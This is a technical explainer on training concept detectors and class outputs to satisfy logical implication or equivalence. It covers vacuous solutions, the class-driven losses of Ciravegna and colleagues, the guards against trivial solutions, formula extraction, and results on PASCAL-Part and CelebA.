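# Training concept detectors and class outputs to satisfy logical implication or equivalence

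## Concepts, classes and what it means for one region to contain another

Concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's predictions in words people already use, such as "beak" or "wing", rather than in pixels. Some researchers add a term to the training objective that pushes the network to satisfy a logical rule linking a class it predicts, such as "bird", to these concepts. For instance, the rule might be that the bird output may be on only when the wing output is on. After training, they use the rule as an explanation of the class. But a network can satisfy a rule in useless ways. It satisfies this one, for example, if its wing output is on for every picture. Working out which useless solutions each rule allows takes a little logic and set theory.

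### Outputs, thresholds and active regions

A multi-label image classifier makes a separate decision for each category, so one photograph can count as "bird", "beak" and "wing" at the same time. Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, treat such a classifier as a list of functions, one per output unit. ("FOL" stands for first-order logic, which can express statements about "every x".) Each function takes an input x and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly x belongs to the category. They also call the functions predicates, because you can read the number as a degree of truth. For example, an output of 0.97 for bird gives the statement "x is a bird" a truth value of 0.97.

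"Concept" has no settled meaning in this literature. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) count four uses in their survey, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*: attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar examples that a network forms itself, representative training examples, and fragments of text that describe a class. Logical rules such as "bird only if wing" use the first kind, which the survey calls symbolic concepts. These concepts generally require extra labelling, because somebody has to mark which training pictures show a wing.

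A concept detector is a network output between 0 and 1 for how strongly a named concept is present in the input. A class output is a network output between 0 and 1 for the category that one wants to predict and explain. In the setup of Ciravegna and colleagues, both are outputs of the same classifier, and the user picks which of them to explain in terms of the others. One of their examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits and also predicts whether the digit is even. Here "even" is the class, the ten digits are the concepts, and the hoped-for explanation is that a digit is even exactly when it is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

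Classical logic has only two values, true and false, so the numbers need a cut-off, usually 0.5. An output is active on an input if it exceeds the cut-off, and its active region is the set of all inputs on which it is active. Some papers call this set the support. If the bird output is 0.48 on a photograph of a kite, the photograph is outside the active region of "bird" at a cut-off of 0.5 but inside it at 0.4. A rule that held at the first cut-off may therefore fail at the second.

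An active region here is a set of whole inputs. If the active region of "wing" contains that of "bird", then every picture that switches on the bird output also switches on the wing output, wherever the wing appears in the picture. Elsewhere, "region" often means a patch of an image. *Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau and colleagues, compares the area of each picture where a hidden unit responds strongly with the pixels that annotators marked as showing a concept, and counts the unit as a detector if the overlap across the data set exceeds 0.04. In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), by Crabbé and van der Schaar, the region is a part of the network's latent space, the space of its internal representations.

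### The arrow and its two directions

The rules use the arrow of classical logic, "A → B", usually read "if A, then B". Its meaning is this table and nothing more:

| A | B | A → B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains, the conditional is false only when A, the premise, is true and B, the conclusion, is false. The last two rows, where a false premise makes the whole statement true, often seem odd to newcomers, but they are easier to accept when the statement covers many cases. A picture of a teapot is no evidence against "every bird in this collection has wings", so the table counts the teapot as a case in which the rule holds.

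An implication therefore rules out very little. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the driving rule (green ∧ clear) → forward, meaning that if the light is green and (∧) the road is clear, the car moves forward. The three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, and the rule forbids only the one where the car stands still at a green light with a clear road. The other seven satisfy the rule, including driving forward on red into a blocked road.

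The table shows that the statement "for every x, A(x) → B(x)" fails only if some input x makes A true and B false, meaning that x lies inside the active region of A and outside that of B. If there is no such x, every member of A's region is also a member of B's. The statement is therefore true exactly when B's active region contains A's, written A ⊆ B in set notation.

The double arrow, "A ↔ B", is true when A and B are both true or both false. It is the same as A → B together with B → A, so each region contains the other. Two outputs are therefore equivalent exactly when their active regions are equal.

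The direction of a one-way implication between a concept and a class determines what kind of explanation it gives. A concept is necessary if the class implies it, in which case the concept's set contains the class, and sufficient if it implies the class, in which case its set lies inside the class. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with green balls in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*. Being green and being a ball are both necessary for being a green ball, so the set of green balls lies inside the set of green things and inside the set of balls. Being heavy is not necessary, since some green balls are light. Being a green ball is sufficient for belonging to the larger category "green ball or blue stick", so the set of green balls lies inside that category.

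"Class → concepts" makes the concepts necessary for the class. In an example from Ciravegna and colleagues, a pattern counts as a man only if it also counts as containing a hand, a body and a head. "Concepts → class" makes the concepts sufficient, and the equivalence makes them necessary and sufficient. The arrow is easy to write the wrong way round. Poeta and colleagues illustrate a logical explanation with "Beak → Parrot", meant to explain why a network classified one picture as a parrot. "Parrot → Beak" is a far better candidate for a rule that covers all inputs, because "Beak → Parrot" would make a beak sufficient for being a parrot, and any correctly classified duck is a counterexample.

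A second mistake is to read a cause into the word "if." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the sentence "If you touch me, I'll scream." By the table, screaming is a necessary condition for the touching, which sounds backwards because the scream depends on the touch. The logical arrow doesn't express that dependence. It only allows one statement to be inferred from another. An equivalence allows the inference in both directions, while an explanation normally goes only one way. Two outputs of a network can therefore have identical active regions without either influencing the other, which is why some later methods change a concept and observe the class output.

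### Ten images

Suppose a network processes ten images and its bird output is active on the first four. Image 4 shows a bird with its head behind a branch, image 5 a bat, and image 6 an aeroplane. Images 7 to 10 have nothing to do with birds or wings. The last two rows of the table show undesirable detectors.

| Output | Active on images | Relation to the region of Bird | Rule that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
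| Bird | 1–4 | | |
| Beak | 1–3 | inside it | Beak → Bird |
| Wing | 1–6 | contains it | Bird → Wing |
| Feathers | 1–4 | equal to it | Feathers ↔ Bird |
| Never-on | none | inside it | Never-on → Bird |
| Always-on | 1–10 | contains it | Bird → Always-on |

Beak is sufficient for Bird on these images but not necessary, because image 4 shows a bird without a visible beak. Wing is necessary but not sufficient, because the bat and the aeroplane have wings and are not birds. Feathers is both necessary and sufficient.

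Beak → Bird is true on all ten images, but only images 1 to 3 test it. On the other seven, the premise is false, so the rule holds automatically. The detector that never fires makes the premise false on all ten images, so "Never-on → Bird" and "Never-on → not Bird" are both true, and neither is informative. This is called vacuous satisfaction, where an implication holds because its premise is never true. In set terms, the empty set lies inside every set.

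Conversely, a detector that is always on counts as "necessary" for Bird and every other class, because an implication with a true conclusion holds whatever its premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this and the always-off case as oddities of the standard account, on which any falsehood is sufficient for everything and any truth is necessary for everything. For a network in training, both are trivial solutions, because they satisfy the constraint without explaining anything.

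On ten images, a detector can have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 active regions. Sixteen of those lie inside the region of Bird (each of its four images is in or out), 64 contain it (each of the other six is in or out), and exactly one equals it. By this count, equivalence is much stricter than implication in either direction. For a class active on k of n images, 2ᵏ regions lie inside the class's region and 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ contain it, so the rarer the class, the more detectors qualify as necessary for it. Equivalence also excludes both useless detectors, as long as Bird is active on some images and inactive on others. If training shut off the bird output on every image, Never-on ↔ Bird would hold.

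Hardware verification engineers encountered vacuous satisfaction long before this. *Vacuity in Testing*, by Ball and Kupferman, gives the example of the specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which a circuit satisfies if it never sends a request. The paper cites a report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. To detect a vacuous pass, engineers replace part of the specification with the most demanding alternative and check again. The same test works on the ten images. Never-on → Bird still holds when "never true" replaces Bird, so Bird played no part in it, whereas Beak → Bird fails on images 1 to 3 after the same replacement. Replacing the premise with "always true" shows that Bird → Always-on is vacuous too, because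 it still holds, while Bird → Wing fails on images 7 to 10.

Another safeguard is to exclude from the score cases where a rule holds automatically because its premise is false. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) measures how often a model's predictions contradict a rule, as a fraction of the cases in which the premise holds and the data can settle the conclusion. If there are no such cases, the rate is undefined rather than perfect. This convention seems right for concept rules too, since "holds on ten images, three of which test it" is less misleading than "holds on 100% of images". The difference matters in practice because gradient training tends to satisfy rules by making their premises false.

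### Why a rule rather than a score

The main alternative is to give each concept a number for its importance to the class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) introduced the best-known method, TCAV. TCAV first trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from other examples. The classifier gives a direction in which "stripes" increases. For each zebra picture, it then computes whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's zebra score. The importance of stripes for zebras is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would.

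Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the method usually draws its comparison examples at random, so the score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Since 0.5 means no consistent effect, the two runs support different conclusions. Averaging over many runs makes the score more stable. But even perfectly stable scores for two concepts would not show whether the class requires both or whether either is enough.

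The rule Bird → Wing is exact, so a single image with Bird on and Wing off refutes it. An eleventh image, of a bird with folded wings, might be such a counterexample. Rules can also be combined without checking the images again. Beak → Bird and Bird → Wing imply Beak → Wing, because if one set lies inside a second and the second lies inside a third, the first lies inside the third. Rules can also simplify formulas. "Beak or Feathers" is active on images 1 to 4, just as Feathers is, so one can drop Beak from that formula.

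Checking a rule on new inputs requires only the network's outputs, not correct labels. This is useful because accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model obeys rules. Delplanque and colleagues compared models that predict family relations. CompGCN, a neural network, ranked the right answers higher than UniKER, which combines learning with rules (0.912 against 0.874 on a standard ranking measure), but it averaged 426 contradictions per strict rule, against UniKER's 62.5. The gap varied widely between rules. Under one rule, if X is a brother of Y and Y is a sister of Z, then X is a brother of Z. CompGCN violated this rule in 1,160 of 4,626 testable cases and UniKER in 35 of 3,158, but CompGCN did slightly better on a rule about aunts.

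The score still has one advantage over containment between regions, because it measures, though noisily, whether the class output responds to the concept. A rule also describes the network's outputs rather than actual birds, so it can hold even when the "wing" detector responds to something other than wings.

### Two losses

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. The task loss, usually cross-entropy, is large when outputs disagree with the labels. The constraint loss measures how far outputs are from obeying the rule, and it needs no labels. The network minimises

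total loss = task loss + λ × constraint loss,

where λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. With λ near zero the rule hardly affects the weights; with a large λ, obeying the rule can take priority over getting the labels right, and a trivial solution becomes attractive. No value of λ guarantees that the trained network obeys the rule on every input. Bortolotti and colleagues contrast penalties of this sort with an output layer that gives forbidden combinations a probability of exactly zero.

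## Learning the explanation together with the classifier: the class-driven losses of 2020

Most explanation methods fit a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to the predictions of a trained classifier. In *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, Ciravegna and colleagues train the explanation together with the classifier, so that each can change the other. The user picks a class, and the method learns either class → concepts or class ↔ concepts for it. They call the corresponding losses class-driven because the chosen class drives the explanation. In *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation* (2020), Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues had already trained a second network to discover rules among a classifier's outputs, but the user could not choose which class the rules were about.

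### A second network that reads the first

In the experiment on objects and their parts, the classifier has 64 outputs, 16 for whole objects such as "bird" and the rest for parts such as "beak". Each class that the user wants to explain has its own small network, called the explanation function and written ψ. Its input is the classifier's outputs, not the image, and its output is also a number between 0 and 1.

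Suppose the classifier returns 0.9 for bird, 0.1 for beak, 0.8 for feathers and almost 0 for the other categories on a photograph. To explain "bird", the method replaces the 0.9 with 0 and passes the list to ψ. If ψ returns 0.3, the two scores conflict, because the bird output is high but the score computed from the other outputs is low.

From here on, f is the classifier's output for the chosen class and ψ is the explanation function's output on the same image. The constraint losses are

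implication loss = Σ max{0, f − ψ}

equivalence loss = Σ |f − ψ|

where Σ means adding up over the training images. The implication loss charges for every image on which f is above ψ and ignores the rest. The equivalence loss charges for a gap in either direction. Neither formula needs labels, which matters because Ciravegna and colleagues assume that people have labelled only a small part of the training set.

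Four pairs of values show how the losses behave, and how they relate to the rule at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

| f | ψ | Implication loss | Equivalence loss | f → ψ at 0.5 | f ↔ ψ at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | broken | broken |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | holds | broken |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.02 | broken | broken |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | holds | holds |

The first two rows are mirror images, and only the implication loss differs between them. The last two rows are more awkward because the loss is 0.02 where the rule is violated and 0.4 where it holds.

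### What a loss of zero guarantees

If the implication loss is exactly zero, every term in the sum is zero, because no term can be negative. So f ≤ ψ on every training image, and wherever f exceeds a cut-off t, ψ does too. On the training images, the active region of ψ therefore contains that of f for every choice of t.

The converse is also true. If f is above ψ on even one image, say 0.51 against 0.49, then containment fails at any cut-off between the two values. A zero loss is thus equivalent to containment at all cut-offs, which is a stronger condition than a rule at 0.5 requires. This is why the loss penalizes the pair (1.0, 0.6), which satisfies the rule at 0.5 but would break it at 0.8. By the same argument in both directions, a zero equivalence loss means f = ψ on every training image, and hence identical active regions at every cut-off.

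Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and a nonzero total is hard to interpret. An implication loss of 2.0 over a training set could come from two images with f = 1 and ψ = 0, from a hundred images that break the rule by 0.02 each, or from five images with f = 1 and ψ = 0.6, which do not break it. The largest loss on a single image is more informative. If no image has a loss above 0.02, the rule at a threshold of 0.5 can fail only where f lies between 0.5 and 0.52, because for any higher f, ψ must exceed 0.5.

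The two losses compare the raw outputs because gradient descent can't minimise the more direct measure, the number of images that break the rule at a threshold of 0.5. That number usually stays the same when an output changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ciravegna and colleagues note that training never requires computing the active region of ψ explicitly.

### The same losses in fuzzy logic

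Ciravegna and colleagues present the losses as statements about regions. One can also derive them from Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. Giannini, Diligenti and colleagues (2018) list its operations in *On a Convex Logic Fragment for Learning and Reasoning*. If A has truth value a and B has truth value b, then A → B has truth value min{1, 1 − a + b}. When a and b are each 0 or 1, this matches the ordinary truth table. The implication is fully true whenever b is at least a, and otherwise its truth value is below 1 by a − b.

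Put f for a and ψ for b and subtract from one:

1 − min{1, 1 − f + ψ} = max{0, f − ψ}.

This is the implication loss for one image. For the pair (0.9, 0.3), the rule has truth value 0.4, so the loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The equivalence of f and ψ is the conjunction of f → ψ and ψ → f. At least one of these implications always has truth value 1, because either f ≤ ψ or ψ ≤ f, and the other has truth value 1 − |f − ψ|. Łukasiewicz logic has two versions of "and", the minimum of the two values and max{0, a + b − 1}, but both return the other value when one value is 1. So the equivalence also has truth value 1 − |f − ψ|, and the equivalence loss is one minus that, or |f − ψ|.

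Other researchers had used these penalties well before 2020. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) defines a rule's distance from being satisfied as one minus its Łukasiewicz truth value, which reduces to max{0, f − ψ} for a rule with one premise and one conclusion. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015) derives the same objective without assuming degrees of truth. It starts from true-or-false clauses and relaxes the problem of satisfying as many of them as possible by letting variables take values between true and false.

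The choice of "and" matters for "for every x", which Giannini and colleagues replace with a conjunction over the finite training set. With the minimum, one minus the truth of the whole conjunction is the largest loss on any single image. With the Łukasiewicz "and", it is the sum of the losses, capped at 1. The sum in the class-driven losses matches this second reading. It tolerates one flagrant exception more easily than many mild ones. A logician would not read "for every x" this way, but it is probably sensible with noisy images.

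Giannini and colleagues prefer Łukasiewicz logic because many of its formulas give convex penalties, which have no bad local minima. Both class-driven losses are convex in the pair of numbers (f, ψ). But these numbers come out of neural networks, and as functions of the networks' weights the losses are no longer convex. How training reaches a low loss therefore matters as much as whether it does. (Other fuzzy implications pull on the outputs differently, with consequences that a later section takes up.)

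### Three ways to repair one violation

In image 4 from the earlier example, the bird's head is behind a branch. If ψ so far depends only on the beak detector, the bird output might be 0.9 while the beak detector is low and ψ is 0.3. Gradient descent can reduce the loss of 0.6 by changing the weights of ψ so that feathers count as well as beaks, which is the desired repair. It can also lower the bird output, which makes the classifier worse on a correctly recognised bird. Or it can raise the beak detector's output on this image, which raises ψ. The rule then holds, but the detector reports a beak in a picture where none is visible.

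These repairs all reduce the loss at the same rate. Wherever f is above ψ, lowering f by 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.01, and so does raising ψ by 0.01 by either route.

The two outputs differ in how easily they move. Each is a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1, and its slope is output × (1 − output). The slope is 0.09 for the bird output, at 0.9, and 0.21 for ψ, at 0.3, so the same loss pushes more than twice as hard on the z behind ψ. This helps here, because it favours changing the less confident output, but in other cases it is a problem. At f = 0.99 and ψ = 0.01, both slopes are about 0.01, whereas at 0.51 and 0.49 both are about 0.25. The nearly total violation gets about a twenty-fifth of the push that the borderline one gets, so a confident contradiction between the classifier and its explanation can survive a lot of training. Cross-entropy does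 not have this weakness, because its logarithm cancels the flat part of the sigmoid.

### How the constraint competes with the labels

The second repair, lowering f, conflicts with the task loss if the image has a label. Ciravegna and colleagues do not analyse this conflict, but we can roughly estimate the λ at which it matters. To simplify, we treat f as a number that training can set freely on each image, rather than as the output of a network with shared weights, and we apply both losses image by image, with weight 1 on the task loss and λ on the constraint loss.

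Take a labelled bird on which ψ is 0. The task loss is −log f (natural logarithm), which is zero at f = 1 and grows without limit as f approaches 0. The constraint loss is f − 0 = f. Training therefore minimises

−log f + λf.

The derivative is −1/f + λ, which is zero at f = 1/λ. If λ is 1 or less, the derivative is negative for all f below 1, the largest allowed value, so the minimum is at f = 1. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at f = 1/λ.

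| λ | Best f on a labelled positive with ψ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 |

When λ is at most 1, the bird output fully matches the label. Between 1 and 2 the output is less confident but still on, and from 2 upwards the constraint switches it off. If ψ is above zero, the best f never falls below ψ, because the constraint loss is zero once f has come down to ψ. For λ above 1, the best f is then the larger of ψ and 1/λ.

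Ciravegna and colleagues searched for loss weights between 0.0001 and 0.1. By this calculation, even a weight of 0.1 is ten times too small to move the optimum on a labelled positive and twenty times too small to switch the class off. The constraint still slows training slightly, because it cancels a fraction λf of the upward push from the label, at most a tenth when λ = 0.1.

They also chose among the weights by accuracy on held-out validation images. This is a reasonable way to protect the classifier's accuracy, but it does not account for how often the rule holds. A weight that made the rule hold more often but lowered accuracy by half a point would have been rejected.

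Labelled negatives are simpler under the implication loss. If the image shows no bird, the label pushes f down, and the constraint either does the same or has no effect. Under the equivalence loss, the constraint can also pull f up, when ψ is high on an image without a bird. At ψ = 1 the calculation mirrors the one above, and λ must again exceed 1 before the constraint moves f away from the label.

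An unlabelled image has no task loss, so only λ × max{0, f − ψ} remains. For any positive λ, this term is smallest once f has fallen to ψ. If ψ is 0 on an unlabelled image of a bird, the loss is lowest when the bird output is also 0. A smaller λ, even 0.0001, only makes f fall more slowly.

Because the network shares weights across images, an unlabelled bird that looks like a labelled one will get a similar output, so the label helps keep the unlabelled bird's output up. But the unlabelled birds also pull the labelled one's output down. If m unlabelled lookalikes receive the same f as one labelled bird, and ψ is 0 on all of them, the sum is −log f + λ(1 + m)f, and the critical weight λ falls from 1 to 1/(1 + m). In the object-parts experiment with ten labelled examples for each of 64 classes, at most 640 of the 9,092 training images have labels, which leaves about 13 unlabelled images for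 each labelled one. With m = 13 and λ = 0.1, the best f is about 0.71. With m = 19 it is 0.5, and the class goes off. So the values of λ in the paper may be less harmless than the one-image calculation suggests, at least if the code adds up the losses as the formulas do. If it averages each loss over its own images instead, the factor of 1 + m largely disappears.

None of this is a problem if ψ is right. Ciravegna and colleagues hope to improve a classifier that has few labels by pulling its output for each unlabelled image towards what the image's parts suggest. The danger is a poor ψ, and several kinds of poor ψ have a constraint loss of zero.

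### Useless solutions and the guards against them

Ciravegna (2025) restates the method in a published doctoral thesis, *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning*, and calls the general problem of learning constraints without further conditions "ill-posed", because constant functions solve it. The class-driven version has four weak points, each with a safeguard.

| What can go wrong | Which loss permits it | Guard |
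|---|---|---|
| ψ is always 1 | implication | impose the class's labels on ψ as well |
| ψ copies f | both | overwrite the class's own entry with 0 in the input of ψ |
| f is never active | implication; equivalence too if ψ is also off | the task loss on f |
| f and ψ settle early on a poor compromise | both | train f alone for 25 epochs, then alternate |

**Labels on ψ.** An explanation function ψ that always returns 1 has zero implication loss for every class, like the "Always-on" detector of the ten images. To exclude it, Ciravegna and colleagues apply the label loss to ψ as well as to f, so ψ = 1 is an error on a labelled picture without a bird.

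The guard works, but it changes the purpose of the implication loss. On labelled images, f and ψ now have the same targets, so they are equivalent wherever training meets those targets. The one-way rule differs from equivalence by allowing ψ to be on where f is off. That freedom now remains only on unlabelled images, and even there ψ will tend to generalise from the labelled ones.

This penalises explanations that are good necessary conditions. In the ten images, Bird → Wing is true and informative, although Wing is also active on the bat. But if the bat is labelled "not a bird", ψ = 0.9 on that image gives a loss of −log 0.1, or about 2.3, while the implication loss there is zero. Of the 64 active regions that contain Bird's, labelling the bat and one of the unrelated pictures leaves 16. Labelling all ten images leaves only Bird's own region.

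A guard probably cannot avoid this tendency altogether. One could penalise ψ for being on too often, without using labels, but the smallest region that contains Bird's region is Bird's region itself. Any pressure towards an informative necessary condition is therefore also pressure towards a sufficient one. A designer can control the strength of this pressure, which is high under the label loss.

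If ψ could read the bird output, it could simply return it, and "bird if and only if bird" would satisfy both losses perfectly. Masking prevents this by overwriting the bird entry with 0, but it does not remove copies of the same information elsewhere in the list. In their experiment on faces, Ciravegna and colleagues added opposites to the original attributes, such as "NotBald" for "Bald" and "Female" for "Male". Masking "Bald" leaves "NotBald" in place, so ψ could learn "bald if and only if not NotBald". None of the rules they print uses this shortcut, but the masking they describe does not rule it out. The other outputs could also come to carry some information about the bird output during joint training, since they share a hidden layer with it.

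A classifier f that never predicts a bird would satisfy the implication vacuously. The task loss penalizes this on labelled birds, but it helps on unlabelled birds only through the shared weights. In this method, the same few labels have to keep both f and ψ from collapsing.

**Alternating training.** At the start of training, the outputs of f are close to noise. If ψ learns to imitate them while the constraint pulls f towards ψ, the two can converge on outputs that have little to do with birds. Ciravegna and colleagues warn that the constraint losses might dominate the optimisation if everything trains at once. They therefore train in four stages, each with 25 epochs (passes through the training data) on f while ψ is frozen, then 10 on ψ while f is frozen. The first 25 epochs on f use only the labels. In total f gets 100 epochs, the same as the ordinary classifier they compare it with, and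 ψ gets 40.

Freezing determines which of the three repairs of image 4 training can make. While f is frozen, training can only change ψ, so it can add feathers to the explanation but can't change the bird output or the beak detector. While ψ is frozen, it can make only those two unwelcome changes. Alternation still allows them, but it first corrects what it can by changing ψ, then changes f to correct the violations that remain.

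There is good evidence that training in alternating stages helps only where labels are very scarce, and the evidence elsewhere is weak. The available comparisons all use the predecessor paper's mutual-information method, which rewards rules for carrying information about the classifier's outputs, rather than the class-driven losses. In that paper, Ciravegna and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and whether they are even or odd, and counted a prediction as correct only if all twelve outputs were right. With one labelled example per class, training in stages reached 46.5%, training everything at once 38.7%, and the classifier alone 31.7%. With ten examples per class, the two ways of training were almost level, at 71.5% and 71.6%. They were also close on object parts with all labels available, scoring 63.8 and 63.7 on F1, which combines missed detections and false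 alarms. The thesis repeats the comparison on object parts with 100 labelled examples per class and finds an advantage for stages, but from a single random starting point.

Ciravegna also states that the alternating procedure is guaranteed to converge, because every stage reduces the same objective. This argument concerns only the value of the objective, which cannot fall forever. The procedure could still converge to a useless solution, since useless solutions also have low values.

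### Turning ψ into a formula

After training, ψ is still a neural network, and a network with 63 usable inputs is no easier to read than the classifier it is supposed to explain. Ciravegna and colleagues convert it into a formula by treating each neuron as a small logical function.

The method describes a neuron logically by feeding it every combination of zeros and ones and recording whether its output is closer to 0 or to 1. A neuron with 63 inputs would need 2⁶³ combinations, about nine billion billion, so the method first reduces the number of inputs. During training, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1 regularisation) drives many of them towards zero. After that, the method removes each neuron's smallest remaining weight, trains for a few more epochs so that the other weights can adjust, and repeats this until every neuron in ψ has exactly two inputs and so only four combinations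 to test.

In an example from the paper, a hidden neuron takes the classifier's second and third outputs as inputs. It returns 0.0 if both are off, 0.8 if only the third is on, 0.6 if only the second is on, and 1.0 if both are on. Rounding gives 0, 1, 1, 1, which is the truth table of "second or third". An output neuron takes this hidden neuron and another one as inputs, and its rounded value is always the negation of this hidden neuron's, whatever the value of the other. Substituting one formula into the other gives "neither the second nor the third". For each class, the method writes the class before an arrow and the final formula after it, as in "for all x, Bicycle(x) → Saddle(x) or Handlebar(x)".

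Pruning each neuron to two inputs keeps formulas short but limits what they can express. With one hidden layer, the output neuron takes input from two hidden neurons, and each of these takes input from two concepts, so a formula can mention at most four concepts. The rule for even digits needs five, because a formula over four digits would give the same output for the other six, which always include both even and odd digits. A second hidden layer raises the limit to eight concepts, which is enough for this rule.

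*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) later criticised this design, arguing that the weight penalty and strong pruning limit what the network can learn and reduce its accuracy, to the point where a decision tree may be more attractive. This criticism concerns using ψ as the classifier. In the 2020 method, f does the classifying, so ψ's limits mainly make the explanation cruder. But joint training can make f somewhat cruder too, since the constraint pulls f towards what ψ can express.

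Rounding causes a separate problem, because the formula is not quite the function that the constraint loss trained. Suppose a neuron computes the sigmoid of 4a + 4b − 6. It returns 0.88 when both inputs are 1 and 0.12 when only one of them is, so its truth table is that of "a and b". If both inputs are 0.7, they round to 1 and the formula is true, but the neuron returns 0.40, which rounds to 0. The opposite error can also happen, and errors in early layers feed into later ones. In the predecessor paper, Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge that reading the network in this way can introduce approximation errors. A zero loss between f and ψ therefore does not prove that the printed rule holds, even on the training images, so one has to evaluate the formula itself to check it.

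The printed rules also begin with "for all x", which covers every possible image, but the loss penalised violations only on a finite training sample. Ciravegna explicitly translates "for all" into enforcement on a discrete set of samples. On new images, the rule is a prediction that one can test. If it holds in all of n independent tests, then with 95% confidence it fails in fewer than about 3/n of such cases. The object-parts test set has 506 images, which would give a bound of 0.6% if every image counted as a test. For an implication, however, only the images on which the class is active count. If the bird output is on for 30 of the 506, and "bird only if beak or feathers" holds on all 30, the rule could still fail on about one in ten of the images that the network classifies as birds.

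## What the class-driven losses achieved on object parts and faces

Ciravegna and colleagues tried both class-driven losses on photographs of everyday objects and on portraits of celebrities. They hid most of the training labels and measured whether the explanation functions made the classifier more accurate. They also printed some of the rules but did not measure how well these rules describe the network.

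### Two data sets with most labels hidden

The object experiment uses PASCAL-Part, a set of 10,103 photographs with outlines of objects and their parts. Its creators, Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), list each object's parts on the data set's page, *pascal parts*, down to "left front lower leg". Ciravegna and colleagues merged the most specific parts, which left 64 classes, and they count 16 of these as whole objects to explain. A ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers. The classifier f, with one hidden layer of 100 units, took these numbers as input, so the constraint could change only f and not the visual features.

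CelebA has over 200,000 portraits, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "Bald" or "WavyHair". Ciravegna and colleagues added five opposites: NotAttractive, NotBald, Female, Beard (the original attribute is NoBeard) and Old. They explained these five and the five originals. About half of the portraits served as the test set.

The classifier got 10 or 100 labelled examples per class on PASCAL-Part and 25 or 100 on CelebA, and the remaining training images had no labels. This scarcity is somewhat artificial, because Ciravegna and colleagues also used labelled validation images to choose the loss weights and other settings, and anyone who really had those labels would train on most of them. On PASCAL-Part they used 505 validation images, compared with at most 640 labelled training images in the smaller condition. On CelebA they used roughly 10,000, compared with at most 1,125.

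### Gains of at most 1.5 points

The scores below are macro F1 in per cent, which averages F1 over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Each score is the mean of five runs, given with its standard deviation. The mutual-information row shows results for the predecessor paper's criterion.

| Method | PASCAL-Part, 10 labels per class | PASCAL-Part, 100 labels | CelebA, 25 labels | CelebA, 100 labels |
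|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 57.0 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 0.2 | 54.7 ± 0.4 | 60.0 ± 0.1 |
| Mutual information | 58.1 ± 0.2 | 63.7 ± 0.2 | 55.0 ± 0.3 | 60.4 ± 0.2 |
| Implication | 58.5 ± 0.2 | 63.6 ± 0.2 | 56.1 ± 0.1 | 60.9 ± 0.2 |
| Equivalence | 57.1 ± 0.1 | 63.9 ± 0.1 | 55.1 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.2 |

The largest gain is 1.5 points, for implication on PASCAL-Part with ten labels per class. Ten times as many labels improved the ordinary classifier by 6.5 points, so the constraint gave a bit less than a quarter of that gain without extra labels.

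With five runs per method, the standard error of the 1.5-point difference is about 0.16, so random variation between runs can't plausibly explain it. The same is true of both gains on CelebA with 100 labels. Two of the eight gains, both on PASCAL-Part, are only 0.1 points and could easily be noise (equivalence with 10 labels and implication with 100). The gain from equivalence on CelebA with 25 labels is borderline.

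Besides variation between runs, the small size of the PASCAL-Part test set is a source of error, since it has just 506 images for 64 classes. If a part appears in five of them and the classifier finds three with no false alarms, finding a fourth would raise that part's F1 from 75 to 89 and the macro score by 0.2 points, which is half the gain that equivalence achieved with 100 labels. CelebA has about 100,000 test portraits, so single images affect its scores much less.

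The implication loss scored higher than the equivalence loss in three of the four conditions, by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.4 points, and 0.3 points lower in the fourth. It may have done better because it interferes less with the classifier f. An explanation function ψ limited to a handful of concepts often only roughly approximates f. The equivalence loss moves f towards ψ whether f is above or below it, while the implication loss doesn't change f where ψ is higher.

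The extra label loss on ψ, which is unrelated to logic, may also contribute to the advantage. Ciravegna and colleagues describe it as a guard for the implication loss only. But if training passes this signal back through ψ, a "bird" label also helps train the beak and feather detectors. Ciravegna and colleagues did not test the label loss without the implication loss, so its share of the advantage is unknown.

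The mutual-information row raises a similar doubt. On PASCAL-Part with ten labels, this criterion gained 1.1 points without any class-to-concept rule, so much of the benefit there may come from having some second network that ties the outputs together. In their earlier paper, Ciravegna and colleagues gained 2.8 points from it on a smaller version of the task with ten labels per class. They still gained 1.2 points when every training image had labels, so unlabelled images can't explain that gain.

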